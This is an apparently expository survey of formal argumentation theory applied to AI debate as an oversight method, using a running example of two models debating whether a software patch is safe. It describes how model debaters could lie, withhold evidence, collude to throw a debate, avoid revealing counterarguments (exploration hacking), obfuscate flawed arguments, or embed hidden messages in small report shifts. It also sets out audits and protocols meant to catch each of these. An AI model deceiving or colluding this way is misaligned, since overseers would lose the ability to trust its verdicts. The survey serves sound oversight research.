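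Suppose Dr Lee reviewed only an earlier version of the patch. If model A knows this and says she reviewed the final version, it is lying. If it says so without checking any record, it is making a claim without knowing whether it is true. If it says that Lee reviewed the login module and found no fault, but omits the email, it is deceiving the judge without saying anything untrue.

Caminada points out that this kind of deception depends on defeasible reasoning. In classical logic, a listener who lacks a fact may miss a conclusion but won't reach a wrong one. With defeasible reasoning, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that it is a penguin, concludes that it can fly. A judge using the grounded rule can be misled in the same way. If nobody mentions the email, the rule accepts the patch.

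### The judge's rule as the rule of a game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested players to a good outcome. Rahwan and Larson applied it to Dung's graphs in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). In their game, each agent has a set of arguments it can put forward. All the agents reveal some or all of their arguments at the same time, and the judge computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. Ideally, the judge would accept the same arguments as if every agent had revealed everything. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by revealing everything, whatever the other agents do.

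Rahwan and Larson assumed that an external verifier catches and expels any agent that makes up an argument. Agents can still hide arguments, which Rahwan and Larson call "almost impossible to detect in practice". Each of their agents wanted as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face when an audience rejects something they said. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé gave each agent a single argument that it wants accepted. This is closer to AI debate, where a debater cares only about its assigned answer.

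Their example is a chain of four arguments with the same shape as the patch debate before A mentions the review log: d attacks c, c attacks b, and b attacks a. Three agents hold the arguments, and one of them holds both a and d. In the patch debate, that agent would be a developer who wants the judge to accept that the patch is safe (a) but also has the email about Lee's review (d). Lee would want the judge to accept her review (c), and a tester would want the judge to accept that the tests miss the login module (b).

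| What the developer reveals | Grounded extension | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | {b, d} | the tester |
| a only | {a, c} | the developer and Lee |

The developer wins by hiding the email, so the procedure is not strategy-proof. Lee and the tester would gain nothing by hiding anything, because each has only one argument and wants it accepted.

### When hiding does not pay

One argument *indirectly attacks* another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second. If the number is even, the first *indirectly defends* the second. Three arrows lead from d to a, so the developer holds an argument that indirectly attacks its own case. Using these terms, Rahwan and colleagues prove two results about the grounded rule:

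- If agents can hide arguments but not invent them, the procedure is strategy-proof as long as no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks the one it wants accepted.
- If agents can also invent arguments, the procedure is strategy-proof as long as, in addition, no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends the one it wants accepted.

The first result holds because a new argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly. If none of an agent's arguments attacks the one it cares about in either way, each argument it reveals either helps or makes no difference. The extra requirement in the second result ensures that no argument an agent could invent would help it.

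These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the developer also has an argument j, that the team has since added tests covering the login module. If j attacks b and nothing attacks j, the judge accepts a whether or not the developer reveals the email. Rahwan and colleagues also give an exact criterion: the procedure is strategy-proof if and only if an agent whose argument fails under full disclosure could never rescue it by disclosing something else. They admit that this criterion is hard to apply, and it comes close to restating the definition of strategy-proofness.

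Disclosure can also hurt a debater by giving the opponent material for new arguments. These results leave this out because they treat each agent's arguments as fixed. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) gives a formal example in which a player wins by stating one short proof but loses by also stating a longer one, because the opponent can use a step of it. In the patch debate, A might cite both Lee's review and the log entry. B, who has never seen the email, could then notice that the entry predates the final version. A would have done better to leave the log entry out, even though nothing A said attacked A's own case at the time.

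### Applying the conditions to model debaters

A capable model can usually generate arguments against the answer it is defending, so the condition that rules out hiding arguments fails in almost any debate worth having.

Whether the condition for inventing holds depends on what counts as a model's own arguments. If only the arguments it has evidence for count, the condition fails, because the model can make up others that would help, such as that a second engineer also reviewed the module. Rahwan and Larson instead count every argument the agent is capable of putting forward. A language model can put forward nearly any argument, so it has almost none left to invent and the condition is easily met. But its own arguments then include every possible attack on its answer, so the condition for hiding fails even more clearly. Under either definition, the theorems don't guarantee that an honest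 debater does as well as a dishonest one.

An overseer could approximate the external verifier by requiring debaters to cite a record for every factual statement and having software check each statement against the cited record. As with answers to critical questions, this works only for claims that a record can settle.

### An opponent with the same knowledge

The developer in the example got away with hiding the email because nobody else had it. In an AI debate, the opponent can be a copy of the same model with the same documents. If B has the email too, B will reveal it, and A gains nothing by withholding it.

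The same holds whenever both debaters have exactly the same arguments, can reveal as many as they like, and cannot invent any. Whichever debater would win under full disclosure can guarantee the win by disclosing everything, because the judge then sees the complete graph whatever the other debater hides. Shared knowledge therefore makes up for the failed condition on hiding, at least in this idealised debate.

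Real debates can depart from it in several ways. The debaters may not know the same things, for example if A wrote the patch and remembers a failed experiment that it never recorded. Word limits, like the one Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic, may prevent a debater from disclosing everything, and the debater may leave out the arguments that matter. Shared knowledge also helps much less against invention. If A makes up a second review, B may have no document that refutes it and can only ask for evidence, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. And if neither debater has seen the email, both can be honest and the judge will still accept the patch.

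Theorists of AI debate are also trying to design games that reward honesty. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on a protocol in which honest answers are the equilibrium, so no debater could score higher by answering dishonestly. Their intended protocol, prover-estimator debate, offers a fairly weak form of this. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it guarantees only that some strategy beats each dishonest one, and the winning strategy may depend on the dishonest one in a complicated way. The paper gives a protocol with a stronger guarantee. A debater defending a correct claim always wins by breaking claims down honestly and correctly, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is incorrect, the opponent wins with overwhelming probability by honestly following the protocol.

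This is much closer to strategy-proofness, and the paper argues that it also makes training more stable. Rahwan and colleagues keep the grounded rule and ask which sets of arguments make honesty the best strategy, whereas this paper changes the game. But the guarantee applies to a debater that can break down every claim correctly, and an honest model may not be able to do that.

### Claims a debater does not believe

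Sakama's *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) models debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments as a tactic. Each player starts with its own argument graph and revises it as it hears the opponent's arguments. The players take turns, and each claim must defeat the opponent's last one.

*Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) represents each player's beliefs as logical rules and gives the example of a murder trial. The prosecutor says the suspect is guilty because he had a motive, and the defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor cites an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark for the witness to see. The prosecutor has no honest answer and is about to lose, so he says it was not dark because the light in the victim's apartment was on, although he knows the light was broken. The defence doesn't know it was broken, so it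 can't expose the lie.

Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to the speaker's own beliefs, which may allow several coherent views of the facts:

| Type of claim | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|
| Credible | the conclusion, for the reason given |
| Misleading | the conclusion, but for a different reason |
| Incredible | the conclusion holds on some coherent views of the facts but not all |
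| Incorrect | the conclusion holds on none of them, but is compatible with at least one |
| False | the conclusion contradicts all of them |

The prosecutor's claim about the light is incorrect but not false under these definitions, because his own beliefs don't settle whether it was dark. A player is honest only if all its claims are credible. Sakama advises a player who wants to win to choose the claim closest to the truth that still wins, and to use a false one only as a last resort. Misleading claims are pointless in this game, since the player could reach the same conclusion honestly. An overseer would still care about them, because a misleading claim gives her a wrong reason for the verdict.

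Sakama also proves that an honest player wins if it holds all of its opponent's beliefs and more. This result doesn't cover cases where the better-informed debater lies. It also doesn't cover two copies of one model with the same documents, because neither knows more than the other.

### Catching a dishonest debater

A liar may eventually contradict the lie. Governatori and colleagues describe the questioning of a murder suspect whose ID card was found near the scene. He says that someone had stolen it. Later, accused of being the only person near the scene, he says he was inside a certain facility at the time. Nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the two statements can't both be true. The contradiction emerged only because the questioning continued, which is a practical reason to let debaters question each other over several rounds. Governatori and colleagues also cite a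 result that the chance of an opponent catching a lie approaches 1 as the players play more games. Models play many games in training, but getting caught deters a model from lying only if it reduces the model's reward.

In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, Kokusho and Takahashi let an agent say that it suspects the other of hiding a particular argument. The accused agent must immediately reply with a counterargument or lose. This puts pressure on a debater that hides arguments, but an honest debater that can't think of a reply also loses.

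Kokusho and Takahashi simulated these dialogues from 200 starting positions, 50 for each of four ways of dividing knowledge between a persuader and an opponent. They counted the positions in which the persuader won at least as many of the possible dialogues as it lost. When the opponent could be dishonest, a persuader who could also be dishonest met that standard in 36%, 40%, 62% and 40% of positions across the four divisions, compared with 32%, 40%, 60% and 40% for an honest persuader. The largest difference is two positions out of 50, and they found no significant effect of dishonesty. However, these agents made every permitted move rather than choosing the best one, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained to deceive well.

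Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, looked for dishonesty in a participant's overall behaviour, without checking any single claim. They measured three things:

- *Activity* is the share of a participant's turns in which they add an attack or support instead of passing.
- *Opinionatedness* is how consistently their moves push the strength of the main claim in one direction. It is 1 if every move that has an effect pushes the same way, and 0 if the effects cancel out.
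- *Classifiability* is how closely their contributions match the views of some known group.

Kontarinis and Toni predicted that debaters who lie unusually often would be active, opinionated and hard to classify, because they make up extra moves that always help their side and match nobody's real views. They expected debaters who frequently withhold moves to be opinionated but inactive, because they pass when an honest move would hurt them. They tested these predictions on 100,000 simulated debates with 12 participants each.

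About a third of the participants lied more than the average for their debate, and about a third hid more than average. Of those the test flagged for lying, 69% had lied more than average, but the test found only 41% of all those who had. For hiding, 52% of the flags were correct, and the test found 54% of those who hid more than average. This is better than chance, but an overseer who disqualified everyone flagged for hiding would be wrong nearly half the time.

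The test would probably do worse on AI debates. The rules usually fix how often each debater speaks, so activity does little to distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. Both also look highly opinionated, because each argues for an assigned answer. In the simulation, honest participants volunteered true arguments that damaged their own side when they had no better move. An overseer could recreate some of this difference between honest and dishonest debaters by requiring them to disclose the strongest evidence against their answer and checking a sample of debates for evidence they left out.

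### Choosing what to reveal

Many researchers don't consider it dishonest to withhold an argument. Governatori and colleagues treat it as a normal part of adversarial argument, as it is for lawyers, and think it harsh to call a player a liar for doing it. They leave it to the adjudicator to reject invented arguments.

Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, studied this kind of game. Each player has private arguments, and the players take turns adding one or more of them to a shared graph. The proponent has to leave the main claim accepted at the end of each of its turns, and the opponent has to leave it not accepted. A player who can't do this loses. *Collusion* means that both players secretly arrange for one of them to win, and *espionage* means that one player secretly learns the other's arguments. These are the worst-case difficulties under the grounded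 rule, including a later result about redundant arguments:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check whether the main claim stands | polynomial time |
| Find out whether a player has a successful move | NP-complete |
| Check that a move contains no redundant arguments | coNP-complete |
| Find a rigged game that follows the rules and gives the chosen player the win | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| After espionage, find a strategy that wins against every reply | PSPACE-complete |

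Choosing a move is hard because a player with *n* arguments has 2ⁿ sets to consider, and an argument that helps in one part of the graph may do damage in another. Rigging a game is harder still, because the colluders need a sequence of successful moves that leaves the loser with no successful move at the end. Otherwise an auditor could ask why the loser gave up. Maher calls a game *resistant* to collusion if rigging it this way is harder than playing honestly, assuming the standard complexity classes are different.

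The results for espionage seem to conflict with the earlier argument about shared knowledge, because learning the opponent's arguments counts as cheating in Maher's game. Two copies of a model with the same documents can guess each other's arguments without cheating, so one can reveal what the other hides. Keeping arguments private protects a lawyer's client, but an overseer who wants the right answer has little reason to keep the debaters' arguments private.

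### Auditing for collusion

A rule that players must move whenever they can does not prevent obvious collusion. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, shows this with a short game, adapted here to the patch debate. Normally A claims that the patch is safe, B objects that the tests miss the login module, A cites Lee's review, and B wins with the email. If B wants to lose, it can add to its objection an argument k, that emails from this team often get version numbers wrong. After A cites Lee's review, B can still produce the email, but k has already undercut it, so B has no successful move and A wins without either player breaking the rules.

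Maher's remedy is to require *minimal moves*. A player must not include any argument that it could leave out and still achieve its aim for that turn. B's objection about the tests was enough by itself, so adding k breaks the standard. The standard is fair to honest players because a redundant argument never gives them an advantage, and they can still use it later if they need it.

A rule requiring players to use the *fewest* possible arguments would be unfair. Suppose B must answer two of A's arguments. B could use one argument that attacks both, or two arguments that attack one each. If A has a reply that defeats the single argument but only one of the pair, B wins with two arguments and loses with one. The minimal-moves standard allows both options because neither argument in the pair is redundant.

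An auditor can check for minimal moves using only the transcript and its graph. To check whether a debater gave up while it still had a good move, the auditor also has to know what the debater could have said. With people, that would mean seeing their private notes. If the debater is a model, an overseer could give another model the same documents and ask it to look for a successful move, though failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

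No fair standard can catch all collusion. In Maher's simplest counterexample, the opponent has two possible objections to the main claim, and the proponent can answer only one of them. An honest opponent doesn't know which one, so a fair standard has to allow either. A colluding opponent picks the one it knows the proponent can answer. In the patch debate, B could raise a weak objection about the tests and never mention a stronger one, and the transcript would look like an ordinary loss.

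Governatori and colleagues describe a rule that does prevent this, the *naive* semantics. Its extensions are the largest sets of arguments that contain no conflict. If players must move whenever they can, the result depends only on the arguments they hold, so colluders can't change it without getting caught. But the rule ignores which argument attacks which, so a judge using it could not tell an objection from its target. Governatori and colleagues reject it for strategic argumentation for a different reason, that it leaves the players nothing to decide.

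### The limits of worst-case hardness

Maher's results show that collusion is very hard to disguise in some graphs, but they don't show that this is true of typical graphs. A debater with 20 arguments has 2²⁰ possible sets to choose from, about a million, and a computer can test them all quickly. Many debates would be smaller, and two models could rig the five-argument patch debate without any search.

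When the graph is large enough for computational hardness to matter, that hardness can also hinder the audit. Checking that a move is minimal is coNP-complete, and an honest debater may lose because it failed to find a good move, so the auditor would struggle to tell collusion from incompetence. Colluding models also have options that the graph doesn't represent. B could describe the email so vaguely that the judge fails to draw the arrow from d to c, or could avoid looking for the email.

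The reward is probably the stronger protection. Debate training is zero-sum, so a debater that loses on purpose gives up reward, and training should discourage this. Governatori and colleagues compare a colluding player to an agent whose interests differ from those of the client who hired it. Similarly, both copies of a model might share a goal outside the debate, such as getting the patch deployed, and one might be willing to lose for it. An overseer could make a shared goal less likely by using models from two different developers. But those models may differ in what they know and how well they argue, which makes it easier for one to hide something the other would never find.

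## False arguments that nobody refutes, and arguments too complex to check

In one version of the patch debate, B speaks last and argues that the review log's entry predates the final version (f). Nobody answers, so the judge accepts f, d and b and rejects the case for deployment. But f could be false if, for example, the log server is set to a different time zone and Dr Lee actually made her entry an hour after the team finished the final version. The verdict would be the same, because the graph records only that nothing attacks f.

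The grounded, preferred, stable and CF2 rules all accept any argument that has no attacker, whether or not it is true. Under a gradual rule, an argument with no attackers keeps at least its base strength.

### Why an opponent might close the gap

The case for debate is that a capable opponent who is rewarded for winning would attack any false argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example similar to the patch. One model writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version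 is installed.

If every false argument met a reply like that, unattacked arguments would usually be true. For this to happen, five things have to hold:

- **A false case contains something to attack.** Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater could make a misleading case out of correct claims. They added a question to every round about which answer those claims favour, so that the opponent could attack the implication itself.
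- **The opponent can find the error.** In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving accepts that a stronger or very different model could make arguments its opponent can't defend against. An opponent may also sense an error without being able to explain it. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that models may find it hard to turn knowledge they hold as heuristics into step-by-step arguments.
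- **The opponent points it out.** The reward encourages this, but Buhl and colleagues warn of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. It might do this with good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. They have no reliable way to rule this out.
- **The opponent gets a turn.** A had none after f.
- **The judge recognises the refutation.** Whoever draws the graph may miss the attack. The losing debater won't help, either. The instructions for debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments with human and model judges forbade them to concede, so a refuted debater had to keep arguing.

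### The last word

In a chain where each turn attacks the one before, the last speaker always wins under the grounded rule. Model judges that read the transcript directly also seem to favor the last speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral and other contested questions, with three turns each. In the sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's argument before writing its own. Each of the six model pairings held 290 of these debates, and in five pairings the second debater won significantly more than half.

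The only judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how often the last speaker won with a false argument. It also can't separate the benefit of an extra chance to attack from a judge's preference for whatever it reads last. The judge's own leanings probably mattered a lot too. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, even though the models argued both sides and the researchers swapped the order of the arguments.

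In simultaneous debates, both debaters write each turn having seen only the earlier rounds. This removes the second debater's advantage, but with a formal rule it gives an advantage to whichever side opposes the main claim. Suppose that in the final round A argues that new tests cover the login module, which attacks b, while B argues that the patch failed a trial on older phones, which attacks a directly. Neither argument gets an answer, so B's defeats a, whatever A wrote in the same round.

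A closing round without new arguments lets each side point out attacks that the judge has overlooked. It doesn't help A against f, because the point about time zones would be a new argument. If the rules allow new arguments as replies, A can make that point, but the other side can't answer it.

Barnes and Christiano used a rule that could help here, although they introduced it to stop debaters from asking the same question forever. After each round, either debater can give up a small part of its score to continue, and the debate ends when neither does. A debater with a good answer to f would give up some score to present it, so an unanswered argument would be somewhat more likely to be true. But A won't do this if it has no information about the time zone.

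The judge can also attack the last argument by asking a critical question, such as how the log records time, and letting both debaters reply. This is probably the best of these remedies, because it tests the one argument that hasn't been tested, but it depends on the judge thinking of the right question.

### Cheap ties

A debater who can't win may still be able to stop the other side from winning. A is losing once B has cited the email (d). But A can leave all five arguments undecided by citing the review log (e), which conflicts with the email, without showing that the log is more reliable. An invented log entry would work just as well if nobody checked it.

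An argument that attacks itself can do even more damage. Suppose B says that no statement in this debate, including this one, is reliable. The judge can't accept it because it attacks itself, and can't reject it because no accepted argument defeats it. Every argument it attacks is then undecided at best. A judge can refuse to admit statements this sweeping, but conflicting records like d and e are normal in a dispute.

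Whether a tie is worth forcing depends on the burden of proof:

| Who bears the burden | What the company does after a tie | Who gains from forcing one |
|---|---|---|
| A must show that the patch is safe | waits | B |
| B must sustain an objection | deploys | A |

A debater who bears the burden of proof has no incentive to force a tie. If A bears it, citing the log doesn't help unless A can also defeat the email, because the company waits whether A ties or loses. But B can then block a good patch with an email that nobody can verify.

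The overseer can also assign the burden of persuasion for a single disputed fact. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) presents a method for doing this in legal cases. In one example, a doctor is liable for harming a patient unless she can show that she wasn't negligent, and the evidence conflicts on whether she followed the guidelines. The grounded rule leaves her liability undecided, although she should lose under the law. The method first applies the grounded rule, then rejects any undecided argument whose maker bears the burden of persuasion, so that argument can no longer block others. The doctor's claim that she wasn't negligent therefore fails, and she is liable.

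If A bears the burden of showing that Lee reviewed the final version, the judge rejects e and accepts d. The judge therefore rejects c, accepts b and rejects a. The drawback is that B now gains from any doubt it can create about the review.

No way of assigning the burden removes the incentive for both sides, so the overseer has to decide which side's false ties would do less harm. For a login service, a needless delay probably does less harm than a faulty patch, which is a reason to give A the burden. The overseer can still make ties harder for B to force. Calegari and Sartor distinguish the burden of persuasion from the *burden of production*, which requires only enough evidence to raise an issue. In a murder trial, the defendant has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that it wasn't self-defence. Similarly, the overseer could require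 B to produce the email itself before A has to overcome it. B would then need a forged document, rather than just a claim, to force a false tie.

If B had produced a genuine log entry with a misleading time, neither burden would have exposed f. The method changes only undecided arguments, so an argument with no attacker stays accepted even if the debater who made it bears the burden of persuasion.

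### Overloading the checker

Before applying any rule, someone has to check that each argument is valid and that each attack contradicts its target. In first-order logic, a standard language for formal reasoning, no program can complete every such check. A checker therefore has to stop at some limit and give a default answer.

Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation*, based on work with Kuipers published in 2010 and 2017, describes how a participant can make an argument so needlessly complex that the checker reaches its limit. If the checker accepts by default, a bad argument gets through. If it rejects by default, it also loses valid arguments that happen to be complicated, and an agent that keeps rejecting them becomes isolated from the others.

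Computing the grounded extension quickly doesn't help, because the attack comes earlier, when the checker decides what belongs in the graph. Human judges have limits too. An overseer might require debaters to break every argument into steps short enough to check, but the whole argument can still have too many steps to check.

### Obfuscated arguments

In their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. The dishonest debater can build such an argument from plausible subclaims without knowing whether they are true. The honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

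Suppose the patch rewrites 200 functions, and A argues that it is safe because each function still behaves as before. B has seen many rewrites of this size and is almost certain that at least one function is broken, but can't tell which. If exactly one is broken, a judge who checks five at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it.

The judge can't dismiss such arguments, because some honest ones look the same. An author might rewrite all 200 functions correctly and still face a dishonest opponent who insists that one of them must be broken. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound, the other says it contains an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

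Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical example. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and that can be infeasible. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing. They were more worried by physics questions. For every one they had been studying, they thought someone could construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

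The honest arguments were fragile as well. In the written-out examples, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Even 99% certainty may not be enough, because if each of 200 steps independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is only 13%.

An argument graph makes the problem worse. It contains 200 reasons for the patch and no attack on any of them, so the grounded rule accepts everything. If the judge draws B's general doubt as an attack on the main claim, the rule rejects that claim, but B could raise the same doubt about any long argument, including a sound one.

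Gradual rules give longer arguments higher scores. Under DF-QuAD, ten unopposed supporters of strength 0.5 raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.9995, and each further supporter raises it a little more. The formula treats every supporter as a separate reason to believe the claim, but here all 200 functions have to work, so each additional one is another way for the patch to fail. An analyst who marks the reasons as linked gets a single argument with 200 premises, which the grounded rule also accepts because B can't say which premise is false.

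### Making the other side find the error

In earlier forms of debate, B had to name the broken function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse this in *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues in this way until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. In each round, the prover scores points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong, with more points at stake each round.

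Suppose a smaller patch has ten functions, one of them broken, and neither model can identify which. The estimator rates the patch unsafe and gives each function a 10% chance of being broken. To gain on average, the prover has to find a function for which 10% is badly wrong. If it picks one at random and challenges 10% as too high, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Buhl and colleagues describe an obfuscated argument as a way to force a draw in older forms of debate, but in this form the estimator wins if neither side can find the error.

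Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. However, the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2 raised to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. (The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability in an earlier preprint, which had caused an error in the main theorem.) A low ρ means that an argument can survive the failure of some of its parts:

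| Argument | Subclaims that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority | 17 | about 4 |
| All ten steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority | 1 | 50 |

If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but said it did not solve her original examples. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so she had always thought the hard part was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She also pointed out that stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct.

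Many independent pieces of evidence, such as different kinds of tests, could make the case for the patch stable, so that it survives if a few of them are flawed. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but they don't know how often such evidence exists. A judge may also be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, if one engineer wrote all 400 tests and never thought about ending sessions, the tests may all miss the same problem.

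The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles similar problems more simply. The opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the calculation confirms this, the arguer loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. If the original claim is false, the opponent catches the arguer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about one in 1,000, so the overseer would need to run the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching a lie. With a chain of ten necessary steps at each level, the probability is one in 100,000.

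The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it has access only to people's judgements and not to how they reach them. Long arguments in which every step matters will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless someone finds a way around that limit.

### Narrowing the dispute

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried removing the competition from debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that disagree about a question look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains their disagreement. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

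The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had initially been right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate. The researchers presented these results in July 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Separate advice" means that the judge read both models' cases but the models did not interact.

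| Pair of models | More accurate model alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Most of the gain came from the second pair. With the first pair, the judges did better when they read separate advice. On average, a judge would have done slightly better by always following the more accurate model in each pair, though an overseer may not know which model that is.

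The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had little influence on the result. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*, in which the model that started with the right answer gave it up. A formal rule would not catch these, because neither model attacks a false claim once both agree on it.

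The method also assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. With stronger judges and the first pair, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution. An overseer could still have the models search for a crux while keeping them on opposing sides. In the patch debate, A and B could agree that their dispute depends on which version Lee reviewed, and the overseer could then ask her.

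### What honest debaters can still convey

Even if every argument is true and the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only evidence that also points to maintenance failures. In the patch debate, B could choose true objections that make Dr Lee look careless, although nobody asked about her competence.

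Holland and colleagues studied this in a mathematical model of debate, in which a debater reports a probability in each round and its opponent can challenge any report that is too inaccurate. The debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. Each shift is too small to challenge and barely affects the verdict, but the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until most of the message has been conveyed. Adding rounds therefore makes it easier to send a hidden message, even though it also gives an opponent more chances to expose an error.

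Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can expose a persistent shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In their model, a debater whose persistent shift is large enough to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim wins at least 3 times in 5. The judge has to do more checking, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a message. The remedy would be harder to apply to debates in ordinary language, because there is no correct average to compare with B's choice of true objections.

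## Checking a verdict before relying on it

A solver can apply a rule correctly and still return a wrong verdict if the graph is wrong, and the verdict won't show the error. An overseer can work out which mistakes in the graph would change the decision, and can test the whole procedure on debates whose answers she already knows.

### One missed arrow

The five-argument patch debate has five attacks: b on a, c on b, d on c, and d and e on each other. Suppose whoever draws the graph finds each attack with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and never invents one. Models reading real conversations do far worse, but even with this accuracy, the chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

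With all five attacks in place, the grounded rule leaves a undecided. Leaving out any one of them gives a definite answer:

| Missed attack | Grounded extension | Status of a |
|---|---|---|
| b on a | {a} | accepted |
| c on b | {b} | rejected |
| d on c | {a, c} | accepted |
| d on e | {a, c, e} | accepted |
| e on d | {b, d} | rejected |

Missing several attacks doesn't restore the tie. Of the 31 graphs that lack at least one attack, a is accepted in 21, rejected in 10 and undecided in none. Any clear verdict on this debate is therefore wrong, but an overseer can't tell that from the verdict.

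Other graphs are less sensitive to a missing attack. If B adds that the log entry predates the final version (f), there are six attacks and the judge rejects a. Removing c's attack on b, or either attack between d and e, doesn't change this verdict. Removing b's attack on a or d's attack on c gets a accepted, and removing f's attack on e leaves a undecided. The overseer should also try adding plausible attacks, since models invent relations as well as miss them. For example, adding an attack from e to f would make all six arguments undecided.

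### What software can check

Software can easily catch some errors in a graph. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) proposes checking a graph in layers, starting with the checks that are most reliable and take the fewest resources. Ordinary code checks that every arrow connects two existing arguments and that every quoted statement occurs in the source. A solver then evaluates the graph, a language model reviews whatever the software can't decide, and people review only the remaining cases.

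They tested part of this on 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs, inserting 404 structural defects into the graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all the defects but also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It changed its verdict between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct graphs. The ordinary code made no such errors and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

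They propose flagging a graph for review if its main claim comes out defeated or undecided. That makes sense for a text by one author who is defending the claim, but it suits a debate badly, because there the claim may deserve to lose. The structural checks also wouldn't detect a missing attack, since the patch graph is still well formed without the arrow from d to c.

### Doubtful arguments and arrows

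An analyst who is unsure whether an attack belongs in the graph can use an *incomplete argumentation framework*, which marks some arguments and attacks as certain and others as uncertain. A *completion* is an ordinary graph made by keeping or deleting each uncertain item, so *n* uncertain items give at most 2ⁿ completions. An argument is *necessarily* accepted if the rule accepts it in every completion, and *possibly* accepted if the rule accepts it in at least one.

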